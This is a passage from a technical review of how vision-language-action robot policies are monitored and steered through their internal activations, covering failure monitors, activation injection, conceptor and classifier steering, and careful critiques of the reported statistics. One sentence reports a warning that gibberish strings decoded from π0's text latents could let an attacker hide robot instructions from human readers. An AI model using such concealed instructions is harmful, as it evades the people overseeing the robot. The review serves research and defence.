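On π0.5 in simulation, the monitor using named features reached an AUROC of 0.991, compared with 0.988 for one using the full activations. It raised false alarms in 3% of successful rollouts, compared with 6% for the full-activation monitor, and its alarms came a median of 10 steps after the failure began, compared with 25. On OpenVLA, both monitors scored between 0.89 and 1.00. Ahmed and colleagues also tested a rule based only on elapsed time, which the evaluation of the progress probe lacked. This rule raised the alarm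 49 to 158 steps after the failure began, compared with 10 to 28 for the named features, so the monitor does more than detect that a rollout is taking too long.

The explanations are much less reliable than the alarms. The note gave the right type of failure for 15 of 48 OpenVLA failures, about as often as a simple rule applied to the same record. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to the list of concepts, which omits some of the phases that distinguish types of failure.

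π0.5 controlled a physical Franka arm with a robotic hand on two tasks, putting a pot and lid on a stove and stacking cups. The standard monitor scored 0.70 on the stove task and 0.60 on the cups, and both confidence intervals include chance. The best of several variants scored 0.84 and 0.70, and it caught 8 of 11 stove failures with one false alarm in eight successes. Choosing the best variant after seeing the results probably makes these figures too favourable. The notes were right about the failure in three of the eight stove cases that Ahmed and colleagues could score.

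The recording procedure caused part of the difficulty. The operator stopped a failing attempt after about two seconds, so only 9% to 14% of its frames showed the failure, compared with about 65% in the OpenVLA simulations. Letting failures run longer, where safe, would make the test fairer. Ahmed and colleagues have not yet clamped any features on the physical arm.

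## Replacing one task's activations with another's

Scaling a sparse feature changes activations along one direction. Researchers can also copy whole activations recorded during one task into a run of another, without first choosing which directions matter. If the arm then carries out the first task, the copied activations contain enough information to produce it. These experiments also raise a doubt about concept directions in general, because a direction that seems to represent an object may instead represent where that object was during training.

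### Recreating and blending tasks in π0

Li (2025), in *VLAs are Confined yet Capable of Generalizing to Novel Instructions*, recorded activations from π0's backbone during 20 demonstrations of each task in three LIBERO suites. Li kept only the token positions of the instruction and averaged over all $N$ recorded time steps:

$$T = \frac{1}{N}\sum_t h_t.$$

This average, which Li calls a text latent, has a separate vector for every instruction token at every layer. To check whether it encodes the task, Li replaced the instruction with blank spaces and added $T$ to the activations at each step. The table gives π0's success rates over 100 rollouts per suite.

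| Instruction | Object | Goal | Spatial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98% | 95% | 97% |
| Blank | 28% | 16% | 23% |
| Blank, plus text latent | 94% | 82% | 81% |

Li also converted text latents from early layers into the vocabulary tokens they most resembled. The resulting strings look like gibberish, but π0 completed 68% of Spatial rollouts when Li used strings from the third layer as instructions. Most of these strings contain a word that hints at the task, such as "stove" or "cookie", which may be enough to identify one of ten familiar tasks. Li warns that an attacker could use such strings to hide instructions from human readers.

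Text latents can also chain parts of two tasks. π0 can put cream cheese in a bowl and put a bowl on top of a cabinet, but it failed every time Li asked it to put the cream cheese on the cabinet. Li blended the text latents of the two familiar tasks, $T_1$ and $T_2$, while giving π0 the new instruction. The formula simplifies to

$$h'_t = h_t + (1 - 2r)(T_1 - T_2),$$

where $r$ rises from 0 to 1 over the usual length of a rollout. This is activation steering along $T_1 - T_2$, with a strength that falls from 1 to −1. It pushes π0 towards the first task at the start, adds nothing halfway through, and pushes towards the second task at the end.

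On 20 new combinations, with ten rollouts each, blending raised the success rate from 9% to 83%. Simply giving π0 the first task's instruction and switching to the second task's halfway through reached 69%. Most of the gain therefore comes from splitting the task into two stages, although the remaining 14 points are more than chance would explain. Blending also depended on the written instruction, and success fell to 25% when it was blank. Li ran no control with random vectors or with text latents from unrelated tasks.

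Four of the new tasks showed that text latents can direct the arm to an object's usual place rather than to the object itself. In one, Li put orange juice where the wine bottle normally stands and moved the bottle to the cream cheese's usual place. Li then used the text latent and the word embeddings for picking up the wine bottle. Although the bottle was within reach, the arm went to its old position and picked up the juice. Across the four tasks, the arm went to the old position in 85% of rollouts. Instruction tokens in π0's backbone can take in information from the image, so a text latent averaged over demonstrations may well include the object's location.

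The problem extends beyond text latents. In LIBERO-Object, the target is always either in the centre of the scene or at the top right. Li ran all ten tasks with only two instructions, "pick up the cream cheese" for central targets and "pick up the alphabet soup" for the others. π0, π0-FAST, OpenVLA-OFT and UniVLA still succeeded in 86% to 99% of rollouts. When Li moved the targets to other positions, all four models failed every time. Their arms went to the old position and put whatever was there in the basket.

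### Activation injection and the override rate

Grant and colleagues copy activations without averaging them. They record the output of chosen layers at every step of a successful rollout of task A, the source. Then they start task B, the destination, with B's scene and instruction, and overwrite the same layers at each step:

$$H^{B}_{t} \leftarrow H^{A}_{t}.$$

In π0.5 they mainly overwrote the last two layers of the action expert.

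The first version of the study, a workshop paper on 25,000 rollouts and three models, measured only whether the robot completed a task. Grant and colleagues reported that transfer between tasks failed for all of the more than 528 pairs tested. The latest version covers six models and also compares the arm's movements with the movements for both tasks. The comparison shows that the arm often changes its path, even though the robot rarely completes a task.

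The comparison uses cosine similarity, which is 1 for movements in the same direction and 0 for movements at right angles. If $a$ is the movement under injection, and $a_A$ and $a_B$ are the movements of the two tasks without it, then

$$\Delta = \cos(a, a_A) - \cos(a, a_B)$$

is positive when the arm moves more like the source. The override rate excludes near-ties, where the difference is at most 0.05:

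$$\text{override rate} = \frac{\text{number of cases with } \Delta > 0.05}{\text{number of cases with } |\Delta| > 0.05}.$$

Excluding near-ties prevents tiny differences from deciding the result, but it can make a weak effect look strong. Suppose that out of 100 cases, 60 clearly resemble the source, 2 clearly resemble the destination, and 38 are near-ties, of which 10 lean towards the source. The override rate is 60/62, or 97%, if near-ties are excluded, but 70/100, or 70%, if they are counted.

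| Model | Injected rollouts | Destination task completed | Override rate | With near-ties counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 1,968 | 2.6% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 1,079 | 5.0% | 96.4% | 77.9% |
| X-VLA | 3,150 | 0.0% | 99.8% | 52.8% |
| SmolVLA | 720 | 0.0% | 52.1% | 52.1% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 270 | 0.0% | 57.0% | 6.7% |

Counting near-ties makes no difference in π0.5 but a large one in OpenVLA-OFT. It can't fully explain the drop in X-VLA, where near-ties made up 32.7% of cases, because it could lower the rate from 99.8% to no less than 67%. The rest of the drop comes from using the gripper's velocity instead of the model's output, as the last column does for X-VLA and GR00T. When the measure is the model's output and near-ties are counted, X-VLA's rate is even lower, at 39.5%. So the claim that injection takes over X-VLA almost completely depends on the measure used.

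The rates for SmolVLA and GR00T also combine very different results. SmolVLA's 52.1% is the average of two interventions, one in the action expert (78.6%) and one in the backbone (25.6%). GR00T's rate was 85.6% on Goal tasks, 52.2% on Object tasks and 33.3% on Long tasks.

As a control, Grant and colleagues replaced π0.5's recorded activations with random vectors of the same length. Of 50 rollouts, 22% resembled the source, 42% resembled the destination and 36% were near-ties. When near-ties were counted toward whichever task was closer, the source share was 50%, and it was 45.5% in a larger test with 200 rollouts. Disrupting the policy is therefore enough to produce a source share near 50%, which is far below π0.5's 99.6% but close to the overall rates for SmolVLA and GR00T. No random control is available for those two models.

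### Injection or playback

The result for π0.5 is less surprising than it looks, because overwriting the last layer leaves the model almost nothing to decide. That layer determines the ten predicted changes $v_1, \dots, v_{10}$ that turn the starting noise $\epsilon$ into a chunk of movements. In the source rollout, the chunk is

$$A_{\text{source}} = \epsilon_{\text{source}} + 0.1\sum_{k=1}^{10} v_k.$$

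Under injection, the changes are the recorded ones, and only the starting noise is new:

$$A_{\text{injected}} = \epsilon_{\text{new}} + 0.1\sum_{k=1}^{10} v_k = A_{\text{source}} + (\epsilon_{\text{new}} - \epsilon_{\text{source}}).$$

The formula no longer includes the current camera image or instruction. Grant and colleagues give the same formula, and when they reused the source's noise, the output matched the source movement exactly. In that case, the injection is equivalent to replaying recorded motor commands. The same is true of OpenVLA-OFT at any layer if the injection overwrites every token position, because its single transformer has no other route from the image to the output.

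Playback also explains several results that Grant and colleagues offer as support for memorised movements. They fine-tuned π0.5 on 168, 512 or 1,693 episodes and found that injection redirected all 54 rollouts each time. Recorded commands would work equally well for any amount of training data, so this test provides little evidence about whether the policy memorises positions. When they shuffled the recorded steps, 87% of rollouts still counted as overridden, so the measure doesn't require the arm to carry out the source task in a sensible order. Under a stricter comparison of whole paths, which allows for differences in speed, 87% of 338 π0.5 rollouts with the steps in their original order were closer to the source path.

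A test with partial injection looks harder to explain this way. Grant and colleagues mixed a share $\alpha$ of recorded activations with $1-\alpha$ of the model's own. The arm followed the source in 4 of 35 rollouts at $\alpha = 0.25$, but in 34 of 35 at $\alpha = 0.5$. However, they mixed at two successive layers. If the last layer mostly passes on its input, the recorded share of the final output is roughly

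$$1 - (1-\alpha)^2,$$

which is 0.44 for the lower setting and 0.75 for the higher one. The arm switches once the recorded commands form the majority, as one would expect from a weighted average of two sets of motor commands.

On LIBERO-Object, OpenVLA-OFT completed the destination task in 19.7% of rollouts despite the injection. Li's experiment suggests that this is because the suite has only two target positions, so the robot can pick up one object with a movement recorded for another.

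An experiment on a different model, VLA-Adapter, has the same weakness. *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes copying activations into the last of the model's 24 action blocks. When a paraphrased instruction had changed the predicted movement, copying in activations from the original instruction removed 96.8% of the difference. Activations from the wrong task shifted the prediction towards that task. Copying activations into the last block would probably have a strong effect wherever in the model the task was determined.

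Intervening in the middle of a model, before the later layers run, can give a very different result. *STAGE* (2026) includes a small test on OpenVLA with 100 pairs of instructions that name different targets. Copying layer 16 activations from one instruction's run to the other's moved the action towards the new target in only 37% of cases. The average distance to the correct new action rose from 1.29 to 1.34. The copying changed the action by 1.14 on average, so it had an effect, but mostly the wrong one. The copying probably left some token positions unchanged, since overwriting all of them should have reproduced the other action.

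### What the instruction contributes

OpenVLA-OFT barely needed an instruction on LIBERO-Object but failed most LIBERO-Goal rollouts without one. Grant and colleagues also removed or changed the text for other models. With an empty instruction, π0.5's success rate fell from 91.0% to 31.6% on Object and from 92.6% to 5.8% on Goal. X-VLA's fell to 60% and 10%, and GR00T's to 70% and 0%. Each of these models did worse on Goal than on Object, but the size of the drop varied widely. SmolVLA failed all 500 Object rollouts without an instruction, although it saw the same information in the scene as the other models.

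These results reverse Grant and colleagues' conclusion, in the first version of the study, that vision completely dominates language. A previous version reported that π0.5's success rate on Object was 77.0% with an empty instruction and 77.4% with the correct one. The latest tests use 500 rollouts per condition and show that π0.5 needs an instruction.

The model may not need an accurate instruction. When Grant and colleagues told π0.5 not to do a task, it still did the task in 29 of 30 rollouts. Changing the object's name had no statistically significant effect on where the gripper ended up. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* reports a similar pattern from recorded LIBERO-Long demonstrations, without running the robot. Wulff and Cangelosi altered the instructions and then restored the original activations in the action networks of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, one layer at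 a time. Empty instructions and reversed directions, such as "left" for "right", strongly affected the predicted movements, but naming an object that wasn't in the scene had little effect.

### Goals in the backbone, movements in the expert

Grant and colleagues propose that the backbone selects the goal and the action expert holds the movement. The best evidence for the first half comes from editing only the instruction tokens in the backbone. They replaced the instruction with meaningless filler of the same length, then added the average difference between the activations for the real instruction and for the filler. In π0.5 they reduced this difference to a single direction $u$ and scaled it to each token's length:

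$$h'_j = h_j + \rho\,\lVert h_j \rVert\, u.$$

For the other models in the table, they used a separate difference for each token position. Each row shows how often the robot completed the intended task in simulation.

| Model | Filler only | Real instruction | Filler with edit | Filler with random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 8% | 93% | 75% | 4% |
| SmolVLA | 0% | 92% | 52% | 0% |
| X-VLA | 2% | 96% | 56% | 3% |
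| GR00T N1.5 | 3% | 91% | 93% | 10% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 20% | 100% | 27% | 20% |

This is much stronger evidence about how the model works than injection into the last layers, because the expert still had to produce the movement from the current image, and a single direction at an early backbone layer was enough to start the right task in π0.5. Edits taken from a different task led to the intended task in only 2 of 150 rollouts. It would be useful to know how often those edits made the robot carry out the task they came from.

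The edit is also limited to restoring a missing goal in the scene where the researchers recorded it, with no other instruction competing. Its success depends on the layer too. In π0.5, it worked at layers 2 and 5, after an initial test at layers 9 and 13 had failed.

The evidence that the expert holds the movement is weaker. In SmolVLA, injection into the expert sent the arm to the wrong place, while injection into the backbone usually made it stall. But the expert is closer to the output, so changes there would probably affect movement more directly even if both parts held the same information. Probes give some independent support. In SmolVLA, they recovered 58% of the decodable information about the robot's state from the expert and 13% from the backbone. In π0.5, they identified the goal with up to 76.4% accuracy from the backbone and 66.4% from the expert, a modest difference.

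"Goal" may also be too strong a word. Li's text latents came from the backbone too, and they sent the arm to the wine bottle's old position. A backbone edit for "pick up the wine bottle" could therefore select a place, which the expert then turns into a movement. Grant and colleagues tested their edits with the objects in their usual positions, so their results are consistent with the edits selecting either a goal or a place.

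### Injection on a physical UR10e

For the physical test, Grant and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on 335 demonstrations of seven tabletop tasks with a UR10e arm. The unmodified policy succeeded in 160 of 210 rollouts. They then injected activations between two tasks, putting a plush toy in a bowl and stacking a grey block on a blue one, in both directions, overwriting the last two expert layers as they had in simulation.

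| Condition | Stacked blocks when told to move the toy | Moved the toy when told to stack blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded activations | 26 of 26 | 18 of 26 |
| No injection | 0 of 24 | 0 of 25 |
| Random vectors of equal length | 0 of 25 | 1 of 23 |

In all 52 injected rollouts, the arm first reached for the injected target. The eight exceptions in the second column came after the arm failed to grasp the soft toy. The effect is therefore strong and specific to the recorded activations.

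Next they moved the source object 10 to 15 centimetres from its recorded position. In all 50 injected rollouts, 25 for each task, the arm went to the old position and closed its gripper on nothing. When they swapped two blocks, the arm stacked them smoothly but in the wrong colour order.

The playback explanation applies here even more directly than in simulation. Grant and colleagues had to reuse the source rollout's random noise, because with fresh noise the injection was weak and the gripper commands were too large. In a simulated check, fresh noise had caused errors two to nearly four times the size of the movement. With matched noise and the last layer overwritten, the model outputs the recorded commands. These commands don't account for the object's new position, so the arm had to miss. Sending the recorded commands to the arm without any neural network would produce the same result.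 *The Hitchhiker's Guide* lists a single pass per output among the properties that interpretability tools for text models rely on. π0.5 instead takes ten passes starting from random noise, so the injection's effect depended on matching that noise.

The most informative result is the control without injection, in which the unmodified policy received the source task's instruction and reached for the object in its new position. This version of π0.5 evidently used the camera to find objects at that distance. The experiment shows that the expert's final activations contain movements towards fixed coordinates, as they must to control an arm, but not that the policy itself has memorised those coordinates. The evidence for memorised positions comes from the LIBERO tests by Li and others, where unmodified models go to the old positions.

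The test also covers only one model and one pair of tasks, as Grant and colleagues acknowledge. They add that the recorded movements could be tied to the scene's layout instead of the robot's workspace. If the intervention still lets the model respond to the camera, moving the whole scene together would distinguish the two possibilities.

### When an "object" direction encodes a place

Swann and colleagues steered π0.5 with sparse feature 1902, but their tests couldn't show whether the arm was heading for the plate in view or for the plate's usual location. The same doubt applies to any direction derived from a probe, average difference or sparse feature if the object never moves in the recordings used to find it. Steering sends the arm to the object either way, so a high success rate doesn't show that the direction represents the object rather than its usual location.

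Value vectors can still have this problem, even though researchers name them from the model's vocabulary. A neuron may promote the word "bottle", but after training on fixed scenes, later layers may have learned to associate that word with moving to one place. Directions for speed or height are less likely to have this problem because they do not refer to a particular object.

Researchers have to move the objects to tell the two interpretations apart. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) describes the most careful version of this test so far. Suppose the robot has to pick up an apple on the left, with a banana on the right. Researchers copy selected activations from another run, called the donor, into this one and check which way the arm goes.

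| Donor run | If the activations encode an object | If they encode a place |
|---|---|---|
| "Banana", same positions | right | right |
| "Apple", positions swapped | left | right |
| "Banana", positions swapped | right | left |

The second and third donor runs can each distinguish an object from a place, but the first cannot because it changes only the instruction, as many steering experiments do.

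The study measures the effect by comparing predicted paths. If $p_0$ is the original path, $p_{\text{patch}}$ the path after copying and $p_{\text{ref}}$ the path when the instruction names the other object, the effect is

$$E = \frac{(p_{\text{patch}} - p_0)\cdot(p_{\text{ref}} - p_0)}{\lVert p_{\text{ref}} - p_0\rVert^2}.$$

For example, if the other object is 20 centimetres to the right and copying the activations shifts the path 10 centimetres to the right and 5 centimetres up, $E$ is $200/400 = 0.5$. Both runs use the same random noise, which avoids the problem in the simulated injection experiments.

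In more than 775,000 such interventions on π0.5, MolmoAct2 and MolmoBot, information about the object's identity and its location turned up in different places. In early to middle backbone layers, the activations at the object's name determine which object the arm goes to. In middle to late layers, other text tokens carry the location, and in π0.5 the image tokens do too. So these models do represent objects, at least in some layers, and a direction's meaning can depend on its layer and token position. Averaging over all tokens, as the linear controller and several autoencoders do, would mix identity with location.

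The action expert appears to read mostly the later, spatial information. Copying what it receives from three neighbouring backbone layers moved π0.5's path more than 70% of the way to the other object. A test on a physical robot supports this, with π0.5 succeeding in 67 of 100 rollouts when its expert read only backbone layers 14 to 16, compared with 64 of 100 for the original. However, the tests that separate objects from places use predicted paths from the first moment of a rollout, so nobody has yet confirmed their results in closed loop.

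These findings are consistent with Li's, because Li's models had just been fine-tuned on LIBERO, where each object has a fixed place in most scenes and a model can lower its training error by learning the place alone. Location could also explain the object choices in earlier physical experiments, such as the linear controller's selection of a banana over a fork. If the banana was usually on the same side in the labelled recordings, the probe's direction could represent that side rather than the banana. A few dozen rollouts with the banana and fork swapped and the direction unchanged would show which it represents.

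## Steering towards success with recorded successes and failures

Researchers can give a direction the wrong name, as the moved-object experiments show. They can avoid naming directions by comparing a robot's successful rollouts with its failed ones and steering towards whatever distinguishes the successes. Labelling the rollouts takes little effort, because someone only has to record whether each one succeeded. This method aims to make the robot complete its task more often, whereas the linear controller brings a chosen quantity, such as height, within set limits. The comparison requires a policy that sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails.

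In the simplest version, researchers subtract the average activation in failed rollouts from the average in successful ones, then add a multiple of the difference to the model's activations as it runs. The difference vector includes every average difference between the two groups, whether or not it affected the outcome. For example, failed rollouts contain many moments when the gripper is stuck or empty, and moving the activations away from those typical of a stuck gripper may not free the gripper.

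### Conceptors as soft projections

Miao, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)*, use a matrix called a conceptor instead of a single vector. An ordinary projection keeps some directions of the activation space and deletes the rest. A conceptor is a soft projection, which multiplies each direction by a number between 0 and 1. The number is close to 1 where the recorded activations vary a lot and close to 0 where they hardly vary. If $R$ is the covariance matrix of the recorded activations, the conceptor is

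$$C = R\,(R + \gamma^{-2} I)^{-1}.$$

It multiplies a direction in which the activations have variance $\lambda$ by

$$\mu = \frac{\lambda}{\lambda + \gamma^{-2}}.$$

The number $\gamma$, called the aperture, sets how much variance a direction needs in order to pass.

Miao and colleagues fit one conceptor to the successful rollouts, $C_+$, and another to the failed ones, $C_-$. They then look for directions that belong to success and not to failure. "Not failure" is $I - C_-$, and a soft version of "and" combines the two matrices:

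$$C = \left(C_+^{-1} + (I - C_-)^{-1} - I\right)^{-1}.$$

During operation they apply a blend of this matrix and the identity to one layer's activations:

$$h' = \big((1-\alpha)\,I + \alpha C\big)\,h.$$

A steering strength of 0 changes nothing, and a strength of 1 applies the full conceptor. Most of the best settings had a strength of 0.1 or 0.3.

Suppose the activations have only two entries, which vary independently, and the aperture is 1. The first entry varies widely in both successes and failures, and the second varies widely only in successes.

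| | First entry | Second entry |
|---|---|---|
| Variance in successes | 9 | 9 |
| Variance in failures | 9 | 1/9 |
| Success conceptor | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| "Not failure" | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Combined conceptor | 0.10 | 0.82 |
| Multiplier at strength 0.3 | 0.73 | 0.95 |

The activation $(2, 1)$ becomes $(1.46, 0.95)$. Both entries shrink, but the second shrinks much less, so it has relatively more influence on later layers.

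The calculation ignores each group's average activation, because the covariance measures only variation around that average. If the first entry averaged 5 in successes and −5 in failures, it would separate the two outcomes well, but the conceptor would still shrink it. Steering with the difference between the averages would instead increase it.

In π0.5's action expert, the combined conceptor keeps only about 1% of the 1,024 directions. At a strength of 0.1, it therefore shrinks activations by a tenth in almost every direction. Any benefit could come from this shrinking, so a fair control has to shrink the activations by the same amount in random directions.

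### COAST in simulation

For each task, Miao and colleagues recorded 15 rollouts and fitted a separate conceptor. They tested the conceptors on LIBERO-Long, MetaWorld (a set of short tabletop tasks) and RoboCasa (which varies the kitchen, objects and lighting in every episode). The table gives average success rates when the same conceptor is applied at every denoising step.

| Model and benchmark | Unsteered | Difference of averages | Sparse features | COAST |
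|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, LIBERO-Long | 43% | 47% | 60% | 76% |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO-Long | 62% | 71% | 76% | 84% |
| π0.5, ten MetaWorld tasks | 69% | 79% | 77% | 94% |
| π0-FAST, ten MetaWorld tasks | 71% | 71% | 79% | 82% |
| π0.5, RoboCasa | 40% | 42% | 49% | 55% |
| GR00T N1.5, RoboCasa | 59% | 62% | 69% | 75% |

Using a separate conceptor for each denoising step raised π0.5's success rate on LIBERO-Long to 80%. Some gains needed very little data. On a task with two mugs and two plates, π0.5 had succeeded in one of 15 attempts (7%), and steering raised its success rate to 60%. Fine-tuning π0.5 on the successful rollouts, instead of steering it, slightly lowered its average success rate on LIBERO-Long, to 40%.

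Miao and colleagues measured the LIBERO and MetaWorld gains on partly trained models, because fully trained models rarely fail on those benchmarks. They stopped fine-tuning π0.5 after 2,000 of 30,000 steps for LIBERO and 5,000 for MetaWorld. An engineer could get similar gains by finishing the training. The RoboCasa gains, about 15 points, are more relevant in practice because they come from fully trained models.

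It is also doubtful that the test rollouts were separate from those used to choose the settings. Miao and colleagues say they chose the layer, aperture and strength on the 15 recorded rollouts and tested on 30 new ones. With 30 rollouts, about half the success rates should be odd multiples of 1/30, such as 17% or 23%. But all 30 COAST results for π0.5 on LIBERO-Long are multiples of 1/15, and some table captions describe the best rate found in a sweep over settings. If nine settings each had a true success rate of 50% and were tested on 15 rollouts, the best result would be about 69% on average.

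On 26 MetaWorld tasks, COAST raised π0.5's average success rate by 22 points, while an equal shrinking in random directions lowered it by 3. If both methods were tested over equally wide ranges of settings, choosing the best setting can't explain the difference. However, on the ten tasks for which Miao and colleagues report separate results, the random version raised the average from 36% to 61%, compared with 79% for COAST. It must therefore have lowered the average on the other 16 tasks from about 72% to 51%. Much of COAST's improvement on the hardest tasks may come from disturbing a policy that was failing anyway, or from choosing the best setting.

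The role of the failed rollouts is less clear than Miao and colleagues suggest when they report that the combined conceptor consistently beats one fitted to successes alone. The combined version did better on LIBERO-Long, where the success-only version reached 63% with π0.5, but on RoboCasa the success-only version reached 56%, one point above the combined version. They also tried using only the failures, on four MetaWorld tasks that π0-FAST had failed in all 16 attempts. The best settings gave success rates of 38%, 12%, 6% and 0%.

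### COAST on DROID hardware

The physical tests used the public DROID version of π0.5 without further fine-tuning. The robot had to open a drawer, close a microwave and put a toy duck in a cabinet, with 15 trials per task. Steering raised the average success rate by about 40 percentage points, and the steered model did better than unsteered π0-FAST and GR00T on all three tasks.

For the microwave, Miao and colleagues had only one successful rollout to fit the conceptor, and the steered robot succeeded in 46% of trials. With 15 trials, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 25% to 70%. An average gain of 40 points is too large to dismiss as chance, but the hardware tests had no random control, and random shrinking could have helped here as it did on some of the hardest simulated tasks.

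In a timing test, steering lengthened each pass through π0.5 from 127 to 158 milliseconds, and adding a simple vector instead took just as long. Miao and colleagues attribute the delay to the software that intercepts the activations, not to the matrix multiplication used in steering.

### A failure classifier as a steering vector

In *RoboIRS*, Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026) steered a fully trained π0.5 in scenes that differ from its training data. They used 15 tasks from LIBERO-PRO, which changes the background or moves the objects in LIBERO scenes. They chose tasks that the unsteered model completed in roughly 10% to 85% of rollouts, so they could record both successes and failures.

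For each task, they recorded up to ten successes and ten failures and trained linear probes to estimate the probability of failure from an action token's activation $r$.

A failed rollout often begins normally, so labelling all of it as failure would give the classifier incorrect training examples. Lei and colleagues apply the failure label only from the moment the gripper leaves the region it passed through in successful rollouts.

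A classifier's weight vector $w$ then becomes the steering vector:

$$r' = r + s\,\alpha\,\lVert r \rVert\,\frac{w}{\lVert w \rVert}.$$

The steering strength is relative to the activation's length, so $\alpha = 0.1$ adds a vector one tenth as long. The sign $s$ is either +1 or −1.

The classifiers also determine where to steer. Lei and colleagues train one for each combination of layer and action token and test its accuracy on held-out rollouts. In each of the 18 layers, they steer only the token with the most accurate classifier, and only at the last of the ten denoising steps. This gave an average success rate of 66.2%, compared with 57.3% for randomly chosen tokens and 54.3% for steering all tokens in the single best layer.

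They chose the steering strength by trying five values between 0.03 and 0.20 with 20 rollouts each, then ran 150 rollouts at the best value. The search takes at least 100 rollouts per task, which is easy in simulation but slow on a physical robot.

| Method | Average success | Time per pass |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered π0.5 | 44.4% | 134 ms |
| Difference of averages | 62.6% | 136 ms |
| Best of 16 candidate movements | 58.6% | 1,075 ms |
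| RoboIRS | 66.2% | 136 ms |

Success rose clearly on 12 of the 15 tasks. For putting a bowl on a plate with a changed background, the success rate rose from 32.7% to 96.7%. Steering along a random direction left the average success rate at 44.0%, so the gain depends on which direction is used. The classifier's advantage over the simple difference of averages is less certain because it comes entirely from one task, putting milk in a basket.

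Surprisingly, Lei and colleagues chose to add $w$ on six of the 15 tasks, even though it points towards failure, and those six include three of the four largest gains. They suggest that $w$ represents some factor that the policy can have too much or too little of, and they warn that a direction that predicts failure need not cause it. The classifier finds a direction to which the policy is sensitive, but the sign has to be found by trial and error. Ahmed and colleagues had the same problem with π0.5 when they clamped named features and the arm moved the wrong way.

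On a physical robot, Lei and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 with a plain background and tested it with a visually different one. Steering increased successes from 12 to 22 out of 50 trials for removing a memory module from a motherboard, and from 6 to 16 out of 50 for unplugging a USB connector. The combined gain is very unlikely to be chance, but the robot still failed in most trials. In both tasks, steering used the sign that points towards failure.

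The method also raised the success rate of Cosmos Policy, a world-action model, from 35.4% to 55.4% on eight simulated tasks. The experimenters had to steer all 196 tokens that represent the movement, and for each task they chose between two ways of scaling the vector.

### Shift vectors from reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning supplies another comparison, between the same policy before and after it practises a task. Oh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning*, found that much of the change in π0.5 is in a small part of the action expert. During flow matching, the expert needs to know how far the chunk has progressed from noise to movement. Small networks, which Oh and colleagues call Timestep Modules, convert this progress into vectors that adjust the activations before each attention and feed-forward part:

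$$z = (1 + s) \odot \bar h + b.$$

Here $\bar h$ is the normalised activation, $s$ scales each of its entries and $b$ shifts them. Neither $s$ nor $b$ depends on the camera image or the instruction.

When Oh and colleagues kept the changes to these modules and undid all the others, π0.5 completed 95.1% of LIBERO tasks, compared with 96.5% after full reinforcement learning and 87.7% before it. GR00T N1.5 retained far less of its gain, completing 61.3%, compared with 90.3% after full reinforcement learning and 54.4% before it.

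The direction of the shift changed most, so they isolated that change,

$$\Delta b = b_{\text{RL}} - b_{\text{base}},$$

and added $\alpha\,\Delta b$ to the activations of the base policy, which had learned only from demonstrations. There is a separate $\Delta b$ for every attention and feed-forward part at every denoising step, and they added all of them at once. The table shows the best of four strengths for each benchmark.

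| Benchmark | Base policy | After reinforcement learning | Base policy with shift | Best strength | Share of gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | 85.0% | 96.6% | 92.0% | 1.0 | 60.3% |
| LIBERO-Object | 95.4% | 99.2% | 98.8% | 2.0 | 89.5% |
| LIBERO-Goal | 82.8% | 93.6% | 88.2% | 0.5 | 50.0% |
| ManiSkill | 42.2% | 89.1% | 63.8% | 2.0 | 46.1% |
| MetaWorld | 42.8% | 69.2% | 59.4% | 1.0 | 62.9% |

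Steering achieved the highest share of the possible improvement on LIBERO-Object, 89.5%, but this was a gain of only 3.4 points out of a possible 3.8. The largest gain, 21.6 points, was on ManiSkill, another simulated benchmark. On LIBERO-Goal, a steering strength of 2 lowered success from 82.8% to 73.2%, although the same strength worked best on two other benchmarks. The right strength therefore has to be found by testing on each benchmark.

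These results come from adding the same vectors whatever the robot sees or is told to do, so part of what π0.5 gains from practice is apparently a fixed adjustment to how it generates movements. But this kind of steering saves no training, since a laboratory can calculate $\Delta b$ only after completing the reinforcement learning, when it already has a better policy.

### Making a navigation model reason

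The difference between averages can also switch on a behaviour that a model rarely uses. Makowski and colleagues studied AwareVLN, a navigation model that either outputs a movement directly or first reasons in words. In simulation, it reasoned in 12% of its decisions with the camera it was trained on, but in only 3% with a fisheye camera mounted lower, like the one on their robot.

The researchers averaged the activations that preceded reasoning, subtracted the average of those that preceded direct movements, and added the difference at one layer when the model generated its first output token. Across 306 simulated decisions with the fisheye camera, the rate of reasoning rose to 20% at a strength of 0.5, 55% at 1, 90% at 2 and 100% at 4. Random vectors never raised it above 3%. The steering clearly made the model reason more often, but these results don't show that it navigated better.

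The real-world test covered eight scenes and 12 instructions. The robot first ran without steering. If it took a wrong route without correcting itself or got stuck in a loop, an operator turned on steering at a strength of 3. The success rate rose from 37.2% to 74.4%, and the robot recovered from 59.3% of its failures. These percentages are consistent with 43 trials, with 16 successes without steering and 16 recoveries from 27 failures.

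A person triggered every intervention, so the doubled success rate is not that of an autonomous robot. The operator recognised the failure and chose when to act, which may be the harder part of the problem. The procedure also could not lower the success rate, because steering began only after the robot had failed. Almost any disturbance might free a robot from a loop, but Makowski and colleagues report no trials in which the operator used a random vector at the same moment or let the robot continue.

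*SteerAct* (2026) takes a step towards triggering steering automatically for robot arms. It describes using a few successes and failures to select a single internal feature, then comparing that feature's recent rises and falls with recorded patterns to decide when to intervene and how to change the feature. Timing can matter because a feature may have the same average activity in successes and failures but rise at different moments.

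### A general skill or a correction for one task

The reasoning vector is the most general direction in these studies. Makowski and colleagues computed it from simulated images and used it unchanged with a different camera in real buildings. It works across instructions because reasoning helps with many routes, and the model still works out each route itself.

The directions for robot arms appear to be narrower. Lei and colleagues fitted a vector to the task of putting a bowl on a plate against a changed background, then used it for the same task with moved objects. Success rose from 62% to 86%, although the vector fitted to the moved objects had not helped. Most failures in both versions happened because the robot grasped the bowl inaccurately, so the same correction could help with both.

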